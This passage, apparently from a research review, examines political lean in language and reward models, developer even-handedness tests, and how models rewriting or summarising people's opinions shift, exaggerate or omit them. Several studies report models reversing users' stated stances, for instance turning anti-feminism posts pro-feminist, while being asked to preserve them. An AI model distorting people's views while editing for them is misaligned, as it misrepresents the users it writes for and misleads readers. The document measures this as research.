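### Paired statements and reward models

Reward models are easier to audit in one respect, because they output a number rather than an answer that someone has to interpret. Researchers can score a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic and see which scores higher. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) uses 13,855 such pairs, a dataset called TwinViews-13k.

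GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the pairs of left and right statements and was instructed to keep the two sides similar in style and length. In one pair, the left statement calls for more regulation of business to protect consumers and the environment, and the right calls for less to promote innovation and growth. Two of the researchers read random samples and found no statement that was apolitical or inappropriate for its side.

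The match was imperfect, though. A small language model that classified the statements gave the left ones an average probability of 0.81 of being liberal, but the right ones only 0.65 of being conservative. Some pairs also differ in tone. On clean energy, the left statement describes the benefits of jobs and a more sustainable future, while the right one criticizes subsidies for distorting the market and wasting taxpayers' money. A reward model that gives higher scores to constructive language might score the first statement higher whatever its politics. Fulay and colleagues concede that they can't entirely rule out a systematic difference in style.

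They first tested three openly available reward models trained on ordinary human preference data, from the RAFT, OpenAssistant and UltraRM projects. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The gap was wider in the larger models, but these also differed in training data and method, so size may not be the reason.

To reduce the influence of the raters' own politics, the researchers trained new reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets:

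- SciQ, a set of science questions
- FEVER, which contains facts about entities drawn from Wikipedia
- TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to draw false answers from language models
- about 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini generated

They started from three sizes of Pythia, a family of base models with public pretraining data. They trained each of the 12 combinations of model and dataset five times, on different portions of the data.

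Before training, they searched the datasets for political content and removed what they found, which was about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the others. Even so, the reward models scored left-leaning statements higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the larger models usually leaned further left. The 12 results are not fully independent, since they all come from one family of base models and one set of test statements.

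The lean might also have come from wording, for example if words like "not" were more common in both false statements and right-leaning ones. To check this, Fulay and colleagues trained a much simpler model that used only sequences of up to three words. It reproduced the lean on the generated facts but not on the other three datasets. Wording may therefore explain the lean in one of the four datasets, but the researchers do not settle what caused it in the others.

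They also compared topics with a regression that estimates an overall effect of a statement's politics and an adjustment for each topic. The table shows the sum of the two for six of the 15 topics they list. A negative number means left statements scored higher. The two columns use different reward scales, so only the signs and the order within each column are meaningful.

| Topic | Ordinary reward models | Truth-trained reward models |
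|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The ordinary reward models favored the left on all 15 topics except taxation. The truth-trained models favored the left on ten topics and the right on five, though the rightward lean was very small on most of those five. A mediator that used one of the ordinary models to choose among drafts might tilt strongly toward the left on climate policy and slightly toward the right on taxes.

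### Has the reward-model result held?

Later evidence supports the direction of the lean but complicates the explanation. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) tested reward models on value profiles based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of cultural attitudes. The models favored responses with secular values over traditional ones, including more liberal positions on abortion and homosexuality, less emphasis on authority and obedience, and lower national pride. This fits the earlier result on social questions, though it isn't evidence about unions or taxes.

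*EVALUESTEER* also compared the effects of style and values, and found that the reward models consistently favored style over values. If this carries over to mediation, a reward model may select a draft mainly for its style, and incidentally select the draft's political position too.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examined where such preferences come from. The researchers had reward models score every token in their vocabulary as a possible response to a prompt, then analyzed the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens with tools from psycholinguistics. Reward models built on Meta's Llama differed systematically in their values from those built on Google's Gemma. The same differences appeared in the probabilities that the underlying models assigned to words, and were traced to the pretrained models. When the researchers trained their own reward models on different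 base models, controlling for the source and amount of data, they again found inherited differences.

Fulay and colleagues suggested that part of the left lean arises in reward-model training. It may, but the base model evidently contributes too. Two developers could therefore collect the same human ratings and still get reward models with different values if they started from different base models. The lean in the 12 truth-trained combinations may also have come partly from Pythia rather than from anything about truth.

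### Developers grade their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, have both published tests based on written answers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 prompts, with five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The test looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
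- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when there are several legitimate ones
- refusing to discuss politics without good reason

OpenAI used its own GPT-5 thinking model to grade the answers from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored up to 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the reference answers OpenAI prepared did not score zero. OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but this figure is a poor measure of bias in political conversations because most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics.

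OpenAI found that charged liberal prompts pulled its models away from objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. Törnberg and Schimmel found a much stronger response to the conservative questioner. These findings may not conflict, because the two studies measured different things. If a model starts left of center, going along with a liberal user takes it further from neutrality, while going along with a conservative first brings it back toward the middle. The charged prompts may also have differed in how provocative they were.

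Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposing political perspectives, such as a request for a persuasive essay for each party's healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two responses were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Anthropic has since published scores for two later models in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) and another round of results in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

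| Published | Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| November 2025 | Grok 4 | 96% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 | 89% |
| November 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |
| April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 94.9% |
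| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 98.3% |

The 2025 comparison between companies is rough because only some models ran with a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The Claude models, Grok and Llama ran with theirs, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic says system prompts can appreciably change the results, and Claude's included instructions to be even-handed. The September 2026 figures in the table are for models without a system prompt, so Mythos 5.1 did well without such instructions. It improved on Mythos 5 by being more even-handed in answering two kinds of request, those for humorous political stories and those for arguments meant to convince the user.

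In all these tests, the company that trained the model also wrote the standard and supplied the grader. Anthropic did check its 2025 grader, Sonnet 4.5, against others, and it agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of individual even-handedness judgments, compared with 85% agreement among human graders in a similar exercise. This makes simple favoritism toward Claude less likely. But high agreement doesn't prove accuracy, because two language models with the same lean could both miss the same slant.

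By April 2026, Anthropic had three outside organizations working on a broader review of how its models handle free expression, including political conversations. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) refers to the company's 2025 evaluation and gives no new scores.

Models that do well on the even-handedness test don't necessarily score near the center on political questionnaires. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% on even-handedness but well to the left on the Political Compass Test, between −1.10 and −1.18. Llama 4 Maverick was the closest to the center on that questionnaire and by far the least even-handed in Anthropic's test. A model can write equally good essays for both parties and still lean one way when nobody tells it which side to take. A mediator probably needs both to be fair to each side and to have no lean of its own, because it must treat each member's argument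 fairly and then decide what the group's text will say.

### Bias, accuracy or a by-product of safety training?

Hagendorff objects to calling the lean a bias. Developers commonly aim to make models helpful, harmless and honest, and he argues that the last two goals push models to the left. Developers pursue harmlessness by training models to avoid hate speech, exclusion and unfair treatment, which are central concerns of progressive ethics. Conservatives also care about loyalty, authority and sanctity, but he says developers' guidelines leave these out. Honesty means following the best evidence, which contradicts claims such as climate change denial that are more common on the far right. He concludes that a harmless and honest model must lean left, and that removing the lean would undo the safety training.

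This is a reasonable account of how a lean could arise, but it doesn't show that one must. For instance, avoiding harm doesn't settle the abortion debate, because opponents consider abortion a grave harm, and accepting climate science doesn't commit anyone to a particular carbon tax. Hagendorff also cites findings that left-leaning governments tend to have lower inequality and military spending. People who disagree about how much those goals should count will not accept these findings as neutral evidence that left-wing policies do less harm.

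Hagendorff cites Fulay and colleagues as support, and suggests that truthfulness training moved the models left because liberals are more likely to accept the scientific consensus on issues like climate. The results by topic don't fit this explanation well. The truth-trained models had only a small lean on climate change. They leaned left most strongly on labor unions, where there is no comparable consensus, and leaned right on the death penalty. Fulay and colleagues had also removed the political material they found, including questions about climate change, before training. They leave open whether training for truth produces a stronger lean than training for another objective would.

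Researchers also disagree about when the lean appears. Hagendorff attributes it mainly to post-training. His view is supported by an earlier study by Santurkar and colleagues, cited by Fulay and colleagues, which found that base models shifted left after fine-tuning. But the differences between Llama and Gemma reward models show that some values come from pretraining, before developers apply any rules about harm.

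Hagendorff's point about missing values is stronger, since it matches the reward models' preference for less authority, religion and national pride. But if the lean comes from values that developers leave out, they can change it by adding those values. Anthropic says it has trained Claude to respect "the importance of traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints". High even-handedness scores suggest that safety training is at least compatible with treating both sides' requests alike. Hagendorff could reply that these scores only show what a model will do on request, and the questionnaire results would give him some support. But the same questionnaires also count against the claim that the lean is necessary, because the safety-trained models gave conservative answers once the questioner claimed to be a conservative.

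The dispute over accuracy matters less for a mediator than for a chatbot. If four of the five people in a group support a policy, a group statement opposing it would misrepresent them, even if the model is right to oppose it. The mediator could flag a factual error separately and still report the group's opinion faithfully.

### From a lean to a group statement

Most audits ask a model for its own position or for an essay on one side. A mediator receives several people's opinions, often conflicting, and these may affect the output more than the model's default lean does. The questionnaire results show how strongly one sentence about a single person can change a model's answers, but we can't infer from them what happens when the input contains two conservatives, two progressives and someone who is undecided.

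The reward-model audits have a similar gap, because in the paired-statement test the model scores each statement without any information about whose preferences it should predict. The Habermas Machine's personalized reward model also receives the participant's written opinion, which may outweigh a general tendency to score left-leaning text higher.

How much a known lean in the scores steers a group depends on how strongly its members prefer one draft to another. Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 points to every left-leaning draft. The bonus reverses the order of two drafts for a participant who prefers the right-leaning one by 0.1 points, but not for a participant who prefers it by 1 point. The same reward model could therefore change many votes in a group whose drafts are nearly tied and none in a group with clear preferences.

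Another problem with auditing the writing model is that answering a question and rewriting someone else's answer are different tasks. A model that leans strongly left on a questionnaire might still reproduce a conservative's argument faithfully, and one that scores near the center might soften it. Researchers have to measure both the stated lean and these changes in the same models to find out whether one predicts the other.

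## Whether models preserve the opinions they rewrite

Researchers can test whether a model's stated lean affects how it handles other people's views by having it rewrite texts whose position is known, then measuring the position again. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) did this with nine models and 13 topics in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, and also asked the models for their own views.

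### Nine models rewrite other people's posts

The nine models were Google's Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and 32B, Mistral's Ministral 3 8B, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5.6 Luna. The "B" in a model's name stands for billions of parameters.

The human texts came from two older collections in which people had labeled each text as for or against something. The first contains single-sentence arguments from the web about abortion, cloning, the death penalty, gun control, marijuana legalization, the minimum wage, nuclear energy and school uniforms. The second contains Twitter posts about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The models turned the arguments into posts and improved the existing posts. Their standing instructions were to keep "the user's voice and meaning". Each request had three wordings, and a model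 answered each one five times, giving 15 rewrites per text.

The researchers combined five classifiers to score each text's position from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). Each classifier uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For every topic, the classifier averages the lists for the "in favor" texts and for the "against" texts, then scores a new text by which average its list is closer to. The final score is a weighted mean of the five scores. It put about 90% of the human-written arguments and 87% of the human-written Twitter posts on the correct side.

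If a text scores $x_i$ before the rewrite and $y_i$ after it, the drift is $\beta_i = y_i - x_i$. Tsirtsis and colleagues estimated the average drift for each model and topic with a mixed-effects regression, which can be written as

$$\beta_i = b + c\,s_i + u_{\text{text}} + v_{\text{prompt}} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $b$ is the average drift, $s_i$ records which side the original was on, and $\varepsilon_i$ is leftover noise. The terms $u$ and $v$ let drift vary by text and by the wording of the request, so that 15 rewrites of one post don't count as 15 independent pieces of evidence. The samples contained equal numbers of posts for and against, up to 200 of each. If a model sharpened every post by the same amount, the two sides would therefore cancel out and the average drift would be about zero.

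The shifts did not cancel out. Gemma 3 12B moved the Twitter posts toward "in favor" on every topic except atheism, where it moved them toward "against". All of these shifts were statistically reliable, and most of the other models behaved similarly. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered four models, Qwen3 8B shifted the posts least, with a reliable shift only on feminism.

These estimates exclude every rewrite that crossed to the other side of the scale, on the assumption that nobody would publish a post that contradicts their own opinion. Some models produced many such rewrites. The table shows the percentage of texts that crossed over in each direction for a small older model and for GPT-5.6 Luna.

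| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B, for → against | Llama 3.1 8B, against → for | GPT-5.6 Luna, for → against | GPT-5.6 Luna, against → for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 1.2 | 51.7 | 0.9 | 18.8 |
| Climate change | 1.5 | 47.3 | 0.6 | 14.9 |
| Gun control | 1.7 | 28.1 | 0.6 | 20.8 |
| Nuclear energy | 1.9 | 11.1 | 1.6 | 10.8 |
| Hillary Clinton | 2.7 | 10.8 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Donald Trump | 10.3 | 8.8 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
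| Atheism | 17.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Death penalty | 21.1 | 1.5 | 11.2 | 1.6 |

Luna was much more faithful on most topics, but it still reversed about a fifth of the texts against feminism and gun control. On atheism, its few reversals mostly went in the opposite direction from Llama's.

Some reversals look like misread sarcasm. One post mocked the alarm over cracking ice with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax, and Ministral rewrote it as a sincere warning about thinning Arctic ice. This mistake should be rarer in mediation, where participants write a paragraph in answer to a direct question. But sarcasm can't explain why Llama 3.1 8B turned a post tagged "AbortionIsMurder" into one tagged "ProChoice".

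The researchers measured the models' own opinions by having them complete the statement "Regarding [topic], I believe that" and scoring the result in the same way. Across models and topics, stated opinion and drift had a correlation of 0.41, so stated opinion accounts for only about 17% of the variation in drift. On atheism the relationship reversed. The models' stated opinions were favorable, but their edits tended to push other people's posts against it. Asking a model for its opinion is therefore a poor substitute for checking its edits.

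### Political lean or enthusiasm?

The drift toward feminism, gun control and abortion rights looks like the left lean that the questionnaires found. But Gemma 3 12B also made posts about Donald Trump more favorable, which a left lean doesn't explain. Another possible explanation is that models write warmly about any subject. When asked to improve a grumpy post, they produce a hopeful one, and hopeful posts about a person or policy tend to support it.

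In six of the seven models other than the Gemmas, more posts crossed over toward Trump than away from him. The net movement averaged 1.8 percentage points in Trump's favor and 5.5 in Clinton's. If enthusiasm helps both candidates equally and a left lean helps Clinton as much as it hurts Trump, then enthusiasm accounts for 3.7 points (half the sum) and political lean for 1.9 (half the difference). These estimates are weak, because the posts about Clinton may have been easier to turn around and the classifiers put 15% of the human-written posts about Trump on the wrong side, which is more than most of the movements being compared. Still, neither enthusiasm nor a left lean alone would explain why both candidates gained and Clinton gained more.

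The results on nuclear energy also fit enthusiasm better than a left lean, since all seven models moved texts toward support for it, which is not a typical left-wing position. The results on the death penalty are harder to explain by enthusiasm, because all seven moved texts against it, as a left lean would predict. But an upbeat writer might do the same, because it is difficult to argue for executions in a cheerful tone.

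The examples that Tsirtsis and colleagues print may show why atheism seems to fit neither explanation. Several of the posts labeled "against atheism" express Christian faith without mentioning atheism, and a model can make them more fervent. The posts in favor of atheism often attack religion. One claimed that Jesus wasn't real, and Gemma 3 12B rewrote it to say that his story "continues to inspire and challenge us". So the models may have made the posts more favorable to religion, which counts on the scale as hostility to atheism.

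Some of the enthusiasm also came from the instructions. One of the three wordings was a request to make the post "more engaging", and another was a request to improve it, with no definition of improvement. A human copywriter might well have responded the same way, but the experiment had no human editors for comparison.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares human and model revisions of 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their own essay after feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The students' revisions were small and went in various directions, while the models' revisions were larger and moved the essays in a common direction, which the researchers describe as support for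 self-driving cars.

This happened to some extent even when the request was only for minimal edits or corrected grammar. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, since the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and that America was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently". Self-driving cars are not much of a partisan issue, so this is better evidence for enthusiasm than the posts about feminism are.

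But positive words in the essays rose by 37–54% and negative words by 24–38%, compared with changes of less than 5% in the students' own revisions. This looks more like a general increase in emotional language than a shift toward positivity.

In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness. Those who let a model write much of the text were 69% more likely to produce a neutral essay than a control group without a model. These participants chose how much to rely on the model, so people without a firm opinion may have relied on it most. If the effect is real, the model made essays more neutral rather than more enthusiastic.

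*CLEAR* (2025) adds evidence that models don't always make text more positive. When Llama 3.1 rewrote arguments to improve them, sentiment became more negative in about 46% of the texts and more positive in only 27%, though the average barely changed. The amount of enthusiasm probably depends on the request, since improving an argument is a different task from making a post more engaging.

If a mediator had a left lean, its group statements would tilt the same way however the organizer phrased the question. If it were instead enthusiastic about whatever the question proposed, the organizer could reverse the tilt by rephrasing the question. In the high-street example, a mediator with a left lean would favor restricting cars whether the question proposed closing the street or keeping it open, while an enthusiastic one would favor closing it in the first case and keeping it open in the second.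 Running the same opinions under both questions would therefore help to distinguish a lean from enthusiasm.

Tsirtsis and colleagues did not reverse their topics in this way, but they did vary the politics of Gemma 3 12B by adding a sentence such as "You strongly support conservative views" to its instructions. As these sentences became more conservative, the drift in favor of abortion weakened and then reversed. More liberal sentences raised the drift for Clinton and lowered it for Trump. A model's politics can therefore affect its rewrites, and the position score can detect the effect. The result doesn't show how much of the default drift is political, because the researchers supplied the politics.

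### What human readers notice

A position score is a classifier's confidence that a text is in favor, which isn't quite the same as the strength of the opinion. One sarcastic feminist post scored 0.70, then 0.97 after Llama rewrote it as a plain declaration of pride, though its author may have been just as committed all along. Clearer wording should push scores on both sides toward the extremes, so it doesn't easily explain a drift in one direction, but it makes the size of the drift hard to interpret without human readers.

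In the main study of *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults each gave their views on three political proposals as a rating, as bullet points and as a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph from one of these versions, and participants could edit it until it reflected their opinion. A separate group of 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones a model had helped to write.

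On scales from 0 to 100, the writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident, 9.6 points more optimistic and 3.7 points less angry with the model's help. The changes in optimism and anger support the idea of a cheerful house style, which all three models produced. The higher extremity means that people seemed further from the middle, on whichever side they were, so it doesn't establish a drift toward the left or toward the proposal.

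The effects were largest when the model had only the numerical rating, averaging 10.5 points across the 20 qualities that readers rated on these scales. They fell to 6.0 points when the model improved the writer's full paragraph and to 4.8 when it rewrote the paragraph. A mediator that receives full paragraphs should therefore preserve opinions better than one that works from votes or ratings, though not perfectly.

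The writers were a poor safeguard, editing only 23% of the model's paragraphs, mostly lightly, and preferring the model's version to their own 63% of the time. About half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better. They may have been right, because the study treats each writer's own paragraph as the standard, and some people have trouble putting their opinions into writing. But most also said they wouldn't want a model to make their politics seem more extreme, and warning them that this tends to happen had no reliable effect on how often they edited or preferred the model's text. If people approve text that changes how others see their opinions, high endorsement of a group statement is weak evidence that it is faithful. Experiments in which people write with deliberately slanted models can test whether such text also changes the writer's mind.

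Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance didn't reliably help either. Röttger and colleagues had more success using reward models trained on their readers' ratings to choose among several drafts, but users liked the results less. A mediator that chooses the drafts people are most likely to endorse could face the same trade-off.

### Mild opinions suffer most

The loss of moderate opinions shows up more starkly in Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*. They gave a model one of 112 debating propositions and a stance on a five-point scale from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly", and had it write an argument. A second copy of the model, which saw only the proposition and the argument, then chose the stance that the argument expressed. If $T_{kk}$ is the probability that stance $k$ comes back unchanged, the preservation rate for a proposition is

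$$\text{SPR} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} T_{kk}$$

Averaged over all the propositions, guessing would score 0.2 and perfect preservation 1. None of the nine models got above 0.7 with the ordinary prompts. GPT-5.4 scored 0.593, and nearly all of its failures concerned mild or neutral views:

| Initial stance | Preserved by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.6% |
| Agree | 14.7% |
| Neutral | 70.3% |
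| Disagree | 13.6% |
| Disagree strongly | 98.2% |

Asking GPT-5.4 to check its work, with a moderate amount of reasoning, raised its score to 0.775. The most common error was still rewriting a mild opinion as a strong one.

This test is harder than rewriting because the model starts from a bare label and has to invent the reasons. Some of the loss also comes from the second copy's reading of the text. A reader who sees three good arguments for a fuel tax could reasonably guess that the author agrees strongly, and an exploratory comparison with human readers on one proposition suggested that both the writing and the reading contribute. For GPT-5.4, mild agreement and mild disagreement were preserved about equally poorly, so the main problem here is exaggeration rather than a lean. Exaggeration could still produce a lean in a mediated group. If three members mildly support a measure and two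 mildly oppose it, a mediator that treats the majority's support as strong may write a statement firmer than anyone wanted.

### What happens when everyone uses the same editor

A small drift in one post may not matter much, but people also respond to what they read. Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of social influence, the Friedkin–Johnsen model, to study what happens when an AI system edits the posts in between. Each person starts with an opinion $x_i(0)$ between 0 and 1. In each round, they mix that starting opinion with the edited opinions of the people they follow:

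$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_i\,x_i(0) + (1-\lambda_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\,f(x_j(t))$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the person's stubbornness, or how much weight they keep on their starting view. The weight $W_{ij}$ is how much attention they pay to person $j$, and $f$ is what the editor does to an opinion. In the simplest version,

$$f(x) = m\,x + (1-m)\,\nu$$

The editor keeps a share $m$ of the original opinion and pulls that opinion toward a neutral point $\nu$ (nu), the only position the editor leaves unchanged. This has the same effect as giving everybody an extra, unseen neighbor who always holds opinion $\nu$.

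Suppose that everyone has stubbornness 0.3, the average starting opinion is 0.5, and the editor keeps 80% of each opinion ($m = 0.8$) with a neutral point of 0.7. One round of editing moves the average opinion expressed in the posts from 0.5 to $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.54$, a drift of 0.04. After people read the edited posts, their own opinions average $0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.54 = 0.528$. They then write posts based on these new opinions, the editor shifts the posts again, and the second round brings their average opinion to about 0.544. Later changes get smaller until the average settles.

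Tsirtsis and colleagues derive the final shift for a network in which everyone is equally stubborn and the total attention each person receives equals the total they give:

$$\text{long-run shift} = \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)(1-m)} \times \text{one-off drift}$$

With these numbers the multiplier is $0.7 / (0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.2) = 0.7/0.44$, or about 1.59. The one-off drift of 0.04 becomes a long-run shift of about 0.064, and the average opinion settles near 0.564. The multiplier depends heavily on stubbornness. If stubbornness is 0.5, the multiplier falls to 0.83, and the long-run shift is smaller than the one-off drift.

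The multiplier can be high even when the shift is small. If the editor kept 95% of each opinion, the multiplier would rise to about 2.1, but the one-off drift would be 0.01 and the long-run shift about 0.02.

The largest multiplier in the simulations was 8.9 (an earlier version of the paper gave 9.2). The researchers used a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower links, and estimated $f$ from Gemma 3 12B's rewrites instead of assuming a straight line. A fixed 60% of users put every opinion they expressed through the model, and the rest never used it. Starting opinions clustered around 0.25 and 0.75, and each run lasted 100 rounds. The shift was greatest when people were not very stubborn, the two camps were nearly equal in size, and the model favored the smaller one.

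A multiplier of 8.9 is extreme under the formula, which limits the multiplier to $(1-\lambda)/\lambda$ however gentle the editor is. That limit is 2.3 at a stubbornness of 0.3. Reaching 8.9 would require a stubbornness of about 0.1, meaning that people take nine-tenths of their opinion from others. The simulated network doesn't meet all of the formula's conditions, so this limit is only a guide. The model also assumes that readers take edited posts at face value and that news, arguments and events outside the network have no effect. Researchers have tested the original Friedkin–Johnsen model against human behavior, but no one has tested the version with an editor this way.

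A mediated discussion has far fewer than 100 rounds, and the Habermas Machine uses only two. In the worked example, two rounds moved the average by 0.044, close to the one-off drift, so most of the amplification would not have time to build up. Compounding is a more realistic concern when the same model edits for the same people month after month.

The editing experiment also had no groups, since each model rewrote one post at a time. Working from several opinions might keep a mediator closer to what people wrote, but combining them wouldn't remove a consistent drift. Random errors across five people's opinions would partly cancel out in the group statement, but if the mediator shifts all five opinions 0.04 in the favorable direction, even a fair average of them will be 0.04 too high.

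## Whose opinions survive in model-written summaries

A model that rewrites a single post can distort it, but a model that summarizes 300 comments on one page also has to leave out most of the material. Auditors of summaries therefore have to check whose views are missing as well as whose views have changed.

*Inclusion bias* is a consistent tendency to leave out some people's views more than others'. *Misrepresentation* occurs when a summary distorts a view or credits someone with a view they never expressed. Misrepresentation is easier to catch because a reader can compare a suspicious sentence with its source, while an omission leaves no sentence in the summary to check.

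### Scoring a summary against its sources

Ordinary accuracy tests can miss both problems. *When Models Disagree* (2026) examines 1,260 public comments on a US Department of Agriculture proposal about what shops must stock to take part in a food assistance program. It argues that standard accuracy figures can make a model's reading of such comments look valid without showing whether it represents what the public submitted.

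Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, use an invented debate about office spending to illustrate the problem. John wants more money for doughnuts, Paul thinks this is a waste, and Ringo would rather buy pastries. The researchers scored several summaries with BERTScore, which measures how closely the words of two texts match in meaning. A faithful summary scored 0.79, but one that swapped John's and Paul's positions scored 0.72, higher than an accurate paraphrase, which scored 0.62.

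Their alternative scores a summary speaker by speaker. A second language model reads only the summary and reconstructs what each person contributed, and BERTScore compares each reconstruction with the original speech. This lowers the score of the summary with swapped positions to 0.50, and a summary that omits Ringo gets 0.51. The accurate paraphrase gets 0.56, so the method is better at detecting errors than at recognizing good rewording. Three experts checked a sample of 30 reconstructions and judged 96% accurate.

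The comparison measures recall and precision for each speaker. *Recall* is the share of the speech that appears in the summary, so low recall for one group indicates inclusion bias. *Precision* is the share of what the summary attributes to the speaker that the speech supports, so low precision indicates misrepresentation.

### Speaking in the middle of a debate

Cunningham and colleagues applied this method to 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, a period for which the original speeches and official English translations are available. The sample contained 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers from seven party groups. Five models summarized every debate, first by reading the whole transcript in a single pass.

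The researchers then estimated how a speaker's expected score, $\mu$, depended on their place in the debate, $x$, which runs from 0 for the first speaker to 1 for the last:

$$\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \beta_2 x^2$$

The squared term lets the score dip in the middle and recover. They also tested a staged method. In this method, the model summarizes each speech separately under fixed headings (issue, position, argument and proposal), merges the material under each heading, and only then writes the final summary. Putting their published coefficients into the formula gives the following expected scores:

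| Model | First speaker, single pass | Middle, single pass | Last, single pass | First speaker, staged | Middle, staged | Last, staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
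| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The Claude models favored early speakers, while the two small models favored late ones and omitted many of those in the middle. GPT-5 slightly favored early speakers. The staged method evened out the scores in every model, though with the Claude models part of the middle speakers' gain came from lowering the first speaker's score. Gemma's scores stayed very low.

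The simpler fix of instructing the models to give equal attention to all speakers had no reliable effect on the order bias, and GPT-5's summaries represented speakers less accurately with the instruction than without it.

Other audits differ on how much input order matters. Deas and McKeown (2024), in *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives*, tested 11 models on sets of about ten passages from opinion articles. All the models drew most heavily on the first passage, though GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so the least. Order made no clear difference in two other audits, one using news articles and the other up to 1,000 public comments.

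The type of material may explain the disagreement. When hundreds of people comment on one question, many make the same points, so a point that a model overlooks in one comment can enter the summary from another. A parliamentary summary has to report what each named speaker said, so other speeches can't make up for one that the model leaves out. The order of speeches could also become a political problem if a chamber always let certain parties speak first. An organizer collecting public comments can prevent this by shuffling them.

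### Unusual opinions score lower

Summaries of public comments usually don't name the commenters, so an auditor can't reconstruct each contribution. The auditor can instead check how well the summary reflects a particular person's opinion. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) does this with 3,000 opinions from the United States, 300 on each of ten questions, on topics such as tariffs, refugees, health insurance, tipping and internet influencers. Eighteen models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, summarized batches of 10 to 300 opinions.

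The researchers recruited another 4,500 people to evaluate a sample of the summaries. Each person wrote an opinion on one question and rated from 1 to 5 how well a summary reflected it, a measure the researchers call *representativeness*. Participants also rated how informative and neutral the summary was and whether they would approve of policymakers using it, then compared it with a second summary.

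The researchers used these answers to train a small language model as a judge. Like the Habermas Machine's personalized reward model, it predicts a person's rating from their written opinion. Its predictions for representativeness correlated at about 0.5 with people's ratings. It did better than the general-purpose models the researchers tried as judges, but left about three-quarters of the variation unexplained. The judge is therefore better suited to comparing averages over many opinions than to judging individual cases.

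The researchers defined minority opinions in two ways. For the first, they collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Those who answered yes formed the self-reported minority. For the second, they used an embedding model to pick out the tenth of opinions least like their neighbors in meaning.

The program selected outliers within groups. For the tariff question, the groups were people who expected good effects, people who expected bad effects and people who were neutral. For the open-ended questions, they were clusters of opinions on similar themes. One outlier supported tariffs because, in their view, tariffs restart conversations about race. Another, asked how AI had changed their life, described using it to ferment kombucha. These people count as a minority because of what they wrote about, whichever side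 they were on.

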